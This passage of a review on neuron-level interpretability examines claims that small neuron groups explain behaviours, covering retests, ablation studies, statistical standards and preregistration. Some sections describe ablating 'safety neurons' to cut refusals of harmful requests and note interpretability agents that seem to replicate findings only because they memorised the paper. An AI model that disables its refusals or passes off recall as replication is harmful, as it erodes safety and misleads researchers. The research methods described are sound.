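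There is also some doubt about what safety neurons do. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found between 48 and 130 of them in each of ten models, most of which were presumably built to handle images as well as text. Ablating them reduced refusals of harmful requests by 9% to 33%. But a model can stop using stock refusal phrases and still refuse. To check for this, the researchers divided the drop in refusals, as scored by a judge that read the answers, by the drop in answers containing typical refusal phrases. The ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88. In the model with a ratio of 0.09, refusal phrases fell about eleven times as much as refusals did, so its "safety neurons" mostly affected how it worded refusals rather than whether it refused.

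The same paper repeated its search after finding the first group of neurons. In one model, successive rounds confirmed 76 neurons, then 22, then 7. The later ones were backups that the first group had hidden, so even a careful single search would have missed them.

### The retests side by side

The last three rows of the table are retests of the H-neurons.

| Claim | Retest | What held up | Outcome |
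|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron holds nearly all sentiment information | Donnelly and Roegiest | The neuron predicts sentiment and recurs in a new network | Reproduced, but the interpretation failed |
| Class-selective units are the important ones | Morcos and colleagues; Leavitt and Morcos | Some units matter greatly for particular classes | Reproduced, but the interpretation failed |
| A few neurons store a fact | Niu and colleagues | A few neurons shift the probabilities of words | Reproduced, but the interpretation failed |
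| Language neurons can improve a model's use of a language | Mondal and colleagues | Silencing them harms text prediction | Reproduced, but the interpretation failed |
| Safety has a stable location | Li and colleagues | Single procedures can be stable | Held only for some methods and data |
| H-neurons are where hallucination happens | Cavus and colleagues | Detection of false answers | Reproduced, but the interpretation failed |
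| H-neurons detect hallucination in general | Vaddi and Vaddi | Detection within one dataset | Held only on similar data |
| H-neurons control over-compliance | Nguyen | Effect on accepting false information | Partly reproduced; the jailbreak effect became uncertain |

In five of the eight rows, the numbers reproduced but the interpretation failed. At least part of the result reproduced in every row. Some of these labels are debatable, especially for language neurons, where the interpretation that failed went further than the original claim.

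The table can't be used to estimate how often such claims fail across the field. Retests are rare, and these claims were retested and included here because they are prominent. Claims that failed the first attempt to reproduce them may never have become prominent, or the attempt may never have been published.

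## When is a small group of neurons a sound explanation?

Many claims that failed when retested were about something broad, such as safety or competence in a language. The best-supported claims about small groups of neurons concern much narrower behaviors, such as adding two numbers or following "an" with a word that begins with a vowel.

### Finding the group before naming the behavior

Most searches start with a behavior and look for neurons that go with it. Shilov and colleagues worked the other way round. They looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter together, and asked only afterwards what each group does:

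1. They ran the model on ten million prompts, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and scored every neuron by its estimated influence on the model's top prediction. In each of the first 30 layers, they kept the five neurons with the highest scores.
2. They linked two neurons if both made this list on the same prompts far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
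3. They used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting graph into closely linked groups, called communities, and kept those with up to 128 neurons. They repeated this at six settings, from coarse to fine.
4. They tested the communities on nearly nine million new prompts.

The score in the first step multiplies the neuron's activation $a_j$ by a gradient, where $\hat y$ is the most likely next token:

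$$s_j = \left|\, a_j \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

A community passes $\mathrm{Nec}$ and $\mathrm{LayerNec}$ if the divergence is at least 0.7, and $\mathrm{Suff}$ if it is at most 0.2. A prompt counts as explained if at least one community passes all three tests on at least one set of its layers. The neurons spared in $\mathrm{LayerNec}$ and $\mathrm{Suff}$ are called "always on" because they were on the list for more than 20% of prompts.

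The standard for sufficiency is fairly lenient. Suppose only two next words are possible and the model gives the first a probability of 60%. If an intervention lowers this to 30%, the divergence is 0.19, so the group would still pass as sufficient. The standard for necessity is demanding, because removing the group would have to lower the probability from 60% to about 11%.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

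One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top choice is "essential", with a probability of 75%. With the community silenced, the top choice is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues studied six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. They sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed its tests on them.

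| Intervention in the six layers | Median divergence | Mean change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Silence everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

As a control, silencing six randomly selected neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The paper doesn't mention matching these neurons by layer or activity, so the control is weak. Six other neurons that are just as active after "an" would be a fairer comparison.

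The last two rows are much better evidence, because silencing almost any influential neurons can spoil a prediction, but restoring the model's own probabilities requires the right outputs. With only the four always-on neurons left of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers, the median divergence was 3.15. Adding six more reduced it to 0.053.

Strictly speaking, ten neurons are sufficient here, not six. The four extra neurons don't seem to have been chosen to make this example work. In the chat version of the same model, Arora and colleagues had to exclude 12 neurons that turned up in every task they studied, and three of the four are among those 12.

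Silencing only the six neurons also did more damage than silencing nearly all the neurons, including those six. Presumably some of the others make common words more likely regardless of the article, and the six normally outweigh them.

The six neurons have considerably overlapping functions. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of keeping each subset of the six on 100 prompts on which the community had passed. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six and at most 0.07 with any one missing. Removing the two most useful neurons raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. A search that silenced one neuron at a time might have missed all six. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, silencing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

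There is also some evidence of specificity. The full community passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". But that count excludes prompts where the neurons are necessary but not sufficient, so the neurons may still contribute to other predictions. Divergence also measures any change in the prediction, so measuring the total probability of words that begin with a vowel sound would test the community's label more directly.

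### How often would random communities pass?

Each prompt has many chances to be explained by luck. If each of 10,000 communities passed by luck on 1 prompt in 100,000, together they would explain about 9.5% of all prompts. The real communities explain 10.3%, which means little without a baseline.

Shilov and colleagues made a control by shuffling neurons between communities within each layer. Every shuffled community had the same size and the same layers as a real one, and every neuron appeared as often as before. These shuffled communities match the real ones much more closely than six random neurons do. In a smaller version of the experiment, the first 10,000 real communities explained 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones explained 2.91%.

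The shuffled communities therefore did about 29% as well as the real ones. This doesn't mean that 29% of the real passes were luck, because a single neuron that accounts for one layer's contribution to a prediction will usually still do so after being moved to another community. The baseline mainly tests whether the neurons belong together, and the large gap suggests that many of them do.

The definition of "explained" is also generous, since one layer is enough. Under stricter definitions, fewer prompts qualify:

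| Requirement | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer explained | 10.3% |
| At least four layers explained by one community | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers explained by one community | 3.3% |
| At least one layer explained by at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |

The shuffled baseline covers only the one-layer standard. Shuffled communities would probably do much worse at twelve layers, where many neurons have to fit together, so the 3.3% may be more impressive than the 10.3%.

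The method found no small group of neurons for about 90% of prompts. Some of the predictions on these prompts may depend on many neurons at once. For others, perhaps none of the tested sets of layers matters enough for any group to pass. The method may also have missed some groups, particularly those that work across several token positions, because it examines only the last token of each prompt.

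Overfitting doesn't seem to be a problem. The communities explained 10.2% of the prompts used to find them and 10.3% of the new ones. However, both sets came from the same sources, so we can't tell from this how well the communities would explain unfamiliar kinds of text.

In the same experiment, the researchers also ranked neurons by activation times the length of the output vector, without a gradient. The resulting communities explained only 2.74% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities did. Within a layer, this ranking is identical to the one given by the CETT score, which Gao and colleagues used to find H-neurons. They used the scores as inputs to a probe instead of taking the top neurons, so this isn't a direct test of their method. But it suggests that CETT is a poor guide to which neurons influence the next token.

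### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues started with a known behavior, making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured it by $m$, the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. For a set of neurons $C$, which they call a circuit, they calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

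Here $M$ is the full model. In $m(C)$ only the circuit works normally, in $m(\bar C)$ everything except the circuit does, and in $m(\varnothing)$ nothing does. The researchers hold the parts that aren't working normally at their average activations. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, meaning that it is sufficient, and, somewhat confusingly, a completeness of 0, meaning that nothing else can do its job.

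They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, came close to perfect on both measures. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many parts.

Earlier comparisons had favored features partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons, and circuits made of those coordinates had to be about 100 times as large. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap between neurons and features. Results in two Gemma 2 models were similar, so the finding isn't specific to Llama.

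This test is easier to pass than the one for "an" for two reasons. Faithfulness is a ratio of averages, so a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and falls short on others can still score close to 1. Average activations also preserve whatever the sentences have in common, so the circuit has to carry only the difference between singular and plural. The test is a reasonable way to study agreement, but it doesn't show that 200 neurons are enough to produce the sentence.

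The same paper also traced how the chat model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer in ways that fit their labels. This steering result is weaker evidence because the researchers picked the neurons by hand and chose a steering strength for each cluster. In a more systematic test on 50 such questions, they could make the model name the state instead of its capital in more than half of cases by scaling one "say a capital" neuron.

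### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

The most detailed case is in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Much of the addition happens in 28 of the 14,336 MLP neurons in layer 18, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

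To find these neurons, Feucht and colleagues first located the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. They then scored each neuron by how much of its output vector lies along those directions:

$$\omega_j = \frac{\lVert R\, w_{\text{out},j} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out},j} \rVert}$$

where $R$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along them. They kept neurons with a score above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye from the distribution of scores. They did not choose neurons for their ablation effects, so the ablations were a real test. These are the accuracies:

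| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 silenced | Their signs reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

Reversing the neurons' signs did more harm than silencing them, as we would expect if they carry information. For the three units that disabled a 70-billion-parameter model, silencing did more harm than reversing the signs.

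These results lack two useful controls: silencing 28 other equally active neurons, and silencing the entire MLP in layer 18. The second matters because if the behavior survives without the MLP, then its survival with only the 28 neurons intact isn't evidence that they explain it. Silencing the whole MLP would probably impair the behavior, since silencing the 28 alone does, but the "an" example shows that silencing more neurons can do less damage.

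This case is unusually convincing because the explanation describes how the neurons work and predicts particular mistakes. The neurons respond to sums in repeating patterns, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. If the model uses them for this, silencing them should make it confuse 14 with 13 or 15 more often than with 12 or 16. In the months task, silencing just these two shifted probability toward neighboring answers of the wrong parity. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

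In another test, they transferred part of the model's internal state from the months question into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave either the sum that the months question required, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month.

The 28 neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions, but they weren't always sufficient. On a question about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39.5% normally, 23.0% with the neurons silenced and 20.3% with only these neurons kept. The list also seems to be missing some neurons with long periods, because most of the extra errors in ordinary addition involved large numbers.

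A different method found many of the same neurons. When Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in layer 18 by gradient score on addition problems, the top 40 included 17 of the 28. A random 40 would include about 0.08 of them on average. For weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons that matter for that task. These results agree far better than those of the two attribution methods did for refusal. However, the studies aren't fully independent, because three researchers worked on both.

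### Why honesty and hallucination are harder

In all of these cases, a simple rule determines the right answer, which can be given as a single word or number. For example, a plural subject takes "have", and 6 + 8 is 14. Researchers can easily find or write thousands of new prompts and check every answer automatically.

Hallucination has no such rule. Whether "Haydn" is a false answer depends on the question and the facts. A model might give it because it never learned the right composer, confused two composers or misread the question, and each of these errors could involve different neurons. If so, even a good search would find no small group that recurs across false answers.

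Shilov and colleagues included 50,000 quiz prompts from TriviaQA and NQ-Open in their search, but they looked for neurons that produce the model's answer, whether or not it is true. Most of the neuron communities they classified have simpler functions. Of these communities, 42.3% handle common phrases, such as "each other", and only 3.7% handle factual recall, copying or arithmetic. A language model assigned these categories, so the shares are approximate.

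They speculate that a model benefits from giving a small group of neurons to a computation it needs often and has to get exactly right. This would explain why grammar and formatting have such groups. But they didn't test the idea, and their method also finds common behaviors more easily.

Even the meaning of sufficiency is unclear for a trait. If researchers kept only the H-neurons and silenced every other MLP neuron in the same layers, the model might no longer be able to name a composer, because giving a false answer requires most of the same computation as giving a true one. A dishonest answer may also run to several paragraphs, whereas the tests on communities changed the model at a single token. inneratom-ai found that a large model uses many neurons per token, so a short list can account for only a small part of a long answer.

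Neurons can still be useful for controlling broad behaviors. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but this doesn't establish that the same neurons normally produce the behavior.

A more promising approach is to study one narrow decision within the trait. When someone asks about a medicine that doesn't exist, the model's answer begins either with a description of it or with a statement that it is unfamiliar. Researchers could measure the difference between the model's scores for these two openings, on questions about real and invented medicines. They could then hold all MLP neurons except the H-neurons at their average activations, as Arora and colleagues did for verbs. The model would keep much of its general ability to answer, and the test would show whether the H-neurons are enough to distinguish questions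 about real medicines from questions about invented ones.

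## What evidence should such a claim carry?

A test that guards against one mistake can miss another. Correcting for hundreds of thousands of comparisons doesn't fix a confounded dataset, and a clean ablation doesn't show that other neurons couldn't do the same job. Researchers have proposed several standards for claims about the inside of a network, which differ mainly in the mistakes they catch.

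### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples here apply them to neurons.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, random seed or settings | The list of H-neurons changes when researchers resample the data |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | No list of twelve neurons can reproduce a behavior that needs thousands |
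| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two identical neurons could be "the" detector |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | A probe's accuracy serves as evidence that the model uses the information |

More data helps with the first failure but not with the other three. The paper therefore recommends that researchers begin by declaring three things: which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error

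$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\text{model}),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the chosen mix of questions, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer to question $q$, and $D$ measures how far that answer is from the model's. Researchers should report the error that remains for their best explanation, the uncertainty of the result, a comparison with null models, and the scope of the claim. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

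Which explanations survive testing depends on which interventions we try. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. If we only test whether the output stays correct when we keep some neurons and set the rest to zero, then keeping A, B or both works perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between A and B. But if we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, and an explanation that includes only B wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the explanation with both neurons survives. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

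### Tests for a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests. Their circuits are made of connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, but the ideals also make sense for neurons:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
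- Independence: after the researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits that engineers had built into networks passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models passed the equivalence test. One that continues repeated text passed the other two tests, and one that completes Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuit for the sentences about Mary and John and one that compares years failed all three. Removing about half of the connections in the year circuit did not make it less faithful to the model.

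A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant discrepancy, so a small sample makes passing easier. Suppose a circuit counts as equivalent if it outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts, and the true figure is 25%. With 20 prompts, an exact test at the 5% level would miss the problem about 77% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such misses.

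A minimality test can also reject a correct explanation. In the example with neurons A and B, removing either one from the full explanation leaves the output unchanged, so both would count as unnecessary. The test is useful for finding unneeded neurons in a list, but it is a poor way to judge a mechanism that has backups.

Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The name and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary. But under one type of ablation, removing the entire model did less damage than removing either of these circuits. The result was similar for the six neurons for words after "an". Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

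### Saying in advance what would count against the claim

No test can refute a claim that is worded loosely enough. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos tighten one claim step by step, starting with the idea that selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function. This can't be refuted because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A slightly better version predicts that selective neurons exist, but finding some would prove little. The next predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that accuracy on images containing a feature will fall in proportion to how selective the ablated neuron is for that feature. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that ablating a direction across many neurons will do more damage than ablating single neurons.

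Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims also be reproducible and predict behavior on new inputs. They imagine a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are male and all males are doctors. A neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine could represent "doctor" or "male", and more text of the same kind would not show which. To find out whether the model is biased, we need to test it on sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors.

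Even a precise prediction may rest on unstated assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. For example, an ablation study of refusal neurons might rely on the assumptions that no other components take over the ablated neurons' role and that the score measures refusal itself, not just its usual wording.

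Lin and Liu searched the main text of ten well-known papers and found no dedicated section on such assumptions, though only one person coded the papers and they were not a random sample. They also report finding none in a further 30 papers, but this is very weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Even a paper that discloses an assumption, such as that no backups exist, can be wrong about it.

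### Preregistration reaches interpretability

In preregistration, researchers write down their predictions and analysis before they see the data. This limits their freedom to choose whichever layer, threshold or metric happened to work. Several interpretability studies in 2026 tried it:

- *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) links every possible outcome to a claim written in advance. The researchers archived a digital fingerprint of the criteria before taking measurements, so later changes would be detectable. All three of the first-stage tests failed.
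- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pre-training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. Two of the seven results that the researchers had said would refute their hypotheses did occur.
- *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports the opposite of what its preregistered hypothesis predicted about the geometry of autoencoder features.
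- *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) extended a pilot on 40 neurons to 400, with the wording of three possible outcomes fixed beforehand. It also lists the analyses that were not preregistered.

These failures and reversals are encouraging because researchers might otherwise have left them out. But preregistration can't fix a bad design. A researcher could preregister a test that uses a confounded dataset and five random neurons as the baseline.

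*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary, rather than pointless, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost no longer discourages people from trying many versions. The argument applies equally well to ablating neurons. Cheap experiments are also easy to run first and register afterwards, so the paper's template includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried in pilot tests.

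### Benchmarks for the methods

*MIB* evaluates the methods that produce such claims by comparing ways of finding circuits on the same tasks, with the same replacement inputs for ablation. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so nobody can report only the size that looks best. The final score comes from test data that participants can't see, which include new names for the name task. The benchmark also includes a network with a known circuit, so researchers can count how many of that circuit's connections a method finds.

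The benchmark may lead to better methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on it, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. But a method that recovers a circuit for names or arithmetic may fail on refusal, so a good benchmark score can't replace tests of the specific claim.

Other researchers check whether a study's code produces the results it reports. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an AI agent that reruns interpretability experiments, and reports that the code often fails to run. In studies produced by AI agents, some groups of checks for consistency between a study's parts failed at average rates of up to 27.3%. Rerunning code would catch a wrong number but not a circular analysis, which gives the same misleading answer every time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating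 Interpretability Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may appear to replicate a famous finding because it has memorized the paper.

### Testing "twelve neurons cause refusal"

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the checks fit together. Suppose a team believes that twelve neurons cause a 32-layer model to refuse harmful requests.

The team first writes 80 families of harmful requests. Each family has its own topic and template and contains 20 requests, each paired with a similar but harmless one. The team assigns 40 whole families to the discovery data and 40 to the confirmation data, so that no topic or template appears in both. It defines a refusal by what the full answer does, not by whether it contains stock phrases. It also writes down the main test, which is whether replacing the twelve activations with their averages lowers refusal by at least ten points.

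The team may try as many scores, layers and list lengths as it likes on the discovery data. It then freezes the list and the analysis code before running anything on the confirmation data. The twelve neurons lie in five layers.

| Test on the 800 harmful confirmation requests | Refusals |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 90% |
| The twelve neurons at their averages | 68% |
| The twelve with values from other prompts | 71% |
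| 999 matched random sets at their averages | 89% (median), 81% (lowest) |
| All other MLP neurons in the five layers at their averages | 66% |
| All MLP neurons in the five layers at their averages | 50% |

Each random set has the same number of neurons in each layer as the chosen twelve, with similar activations and contributions of similar length. None of the 999 random sets lowers refusal as much as the chosen twelve, so p = 1/1,000.

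The team also tested each layer's neurons separately and used three measures of refusal, making 18 tests on the confirmation data. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 18 = 0.0028, so the main result passes. With 99 random sets, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.01, so no result could have passed. If the team had instead tested neurons in all 32 layers on three measures, the threshold would have been 0.00052, and the team would have needed at least 1,919 random sets for any result to pass.

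The effect is 22 percentage points. Treating all 800 requests as independent would give a 95% interval of about 19 to 25. But requests in the same family resemble each other, so the team calculates the interval from the variation between families. If the effect has a standard deviation of 16 points across the 40 families, the interval is about 17 to 27.

The two ablation types agree fairly well, which makes it less likely that the effect comes from one unusual replacement value. But the model still refuses 68% of harmful requests without the twelve neurons, so they aren't necessary for refusal in general. They aren't sufficient either, because restoring them while every other MLP neuron in the five layers is held at its average raises refusal only from 50% to 66%, which is 40% of the way back to normal.

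The team then looks for side effects. Refusals of harmless requests fall from 4% to 3%, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark falls from 78% to 77%. The team also repeats the search without the original twelve neurons. The next-best twelve lower refusal by 17 points, so the original set isn't the only one that affects refusal.

Finally, the team tests the frozen list on requests from another source and in another format. This is sensible because Lee and colleagues mention a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text that did not generalize to ordinary web text. On these requests, the effect falls to 11 points (interval 4 to 18). The list can't be reused in a different model, because neuron 4,000 of layer 12 in one model has no special relation to the neuron with the same number in another. The team therefore reruns the whole procedure on a different model and finds an effect of 3 points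 (−2 to 8).

| If the team finds this | It can say this about the twelve neurons |
|---|---|
| They predict refusal in new families better than matched neurons do | They detect refusal |
| Ablating them lowers refusal more than ablating matched sets | They contribute to refusal |
| Both types of ablation nearly eliminate refusal | They are necessary for refusal |
| Refusal survives when only they work normally in the five layers, but not when none do | They are sufficient within those layers' MLPs |
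| Refusal changes but the other tasks don't | Their effect is specific among the tasks tested |
| Thorough searches find no rival set | No other known set does as well |
| The procedure also succeeds in other models | Similar groups exist in those models |

The invented results support the claim that ablating these twelve neurons in one model lowers refusal of harmful requests by about 22 points, with little effect on the other tasks tested, and that other neurons can have a similar effect. Writing that twelve neurons cause refusal would overstate the results, because readers would reasonably conclude that refusal depends only on these twelve.

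### When the standards ask too much

A protocol like this would be a bad way to begin a project, because researchers need to explore before they know what to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts work that generates hypotheses. Preregistration also allows exploration, as long as the paper labels it as such. In the example, the team could explore half of its data however it wanted.

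The thresholds are also conventions. Cavus and colleagues treat a Jaccard similarity below 0.7 as a warning, but with short lists a single neuron can determine whether the similarity falls below that level. The thresholds of 0.7 and 0.2 for necessity and sufficiency in the neuron communities are equally arbitrary. Fixing a threshold in advance is still useful because it prevents people from moving it later. But readers learn more from the similarity itself, and from how it compares with the similarity between random lists, than from a pass or fail.

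Some claims don't require evidence that a mechanism is unique. Eswar and colleagues argue that a safety edit should be sufficient, meaning that it produces the intended effect, and specific, meaning that random edits at the same depths don't. They make no claim of necessity or uniqueness. This is a fair standard for an edit, provided that researchers also measure what else the edit changes. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that even "it works" needs a definition, because a benchmark may not resemble the situations in which people will use the model.

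Null models with random weights can be too easy to beat. A language model with random weights produces gibberish and never refuses anything, so any real effect on refusal would beat it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of correction a low bar and suggests harder nulls, such as randomizing a single block or using a partly trained model. Several of these take little compute and need no retraining. Random weights are still a useful null for probes, because sentiment probes on a trained BERT did not significantly beat probes on a BERT with random weights.

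The same paper answers five rival views:

- Better methods will solve these problems without more statistics. The paper replies that many improved methods are themselves statistical remedies. This is only partly convincing, since switching from TopK to JumpReLU did make autoencoder features more stable.
- A network implements one real algorithm, and researchers should find it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but the evidence still has to single that algorithm out.
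- Researchers should prefer the simplest explanation. This helps, but it can't choose between neurons A and B.
- Explanations should be descriptive statistics, without causal claims. That works for describing activations but not for saying that a neuron performs a step.
- Usefulness is what counts. The paper largely agrees, but warns that a test of usefulness with no null model or estimate of uncertainty can still reward a spurious explanation.

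A checklist can also create false confidence. Researchers may paste in a standard list of assumptions, and reviewers may accept a study because every box is ticked. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk, as do Lan and colleagues. To avoid it, reviewers would have to read the assumptions and ask whether the tests could have failed.

### Does anyone require these checks?

There is no sign so far that any conference, journal or AI laboratory requires such evidence. Lan and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that interpretability still had no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to check its claims. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn the same kind of mathematical operation. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare.

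Lin and Liu ask the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their five points to existing submission checklists. Lan and colleagues would rather start with a public platform where researchers post replications and failed experiments and debate guidelines that auditors could later adopt. They cite as a precedent MIAME, a biology standard that specifies the minimum information researchers must report about a gene-expression experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it.
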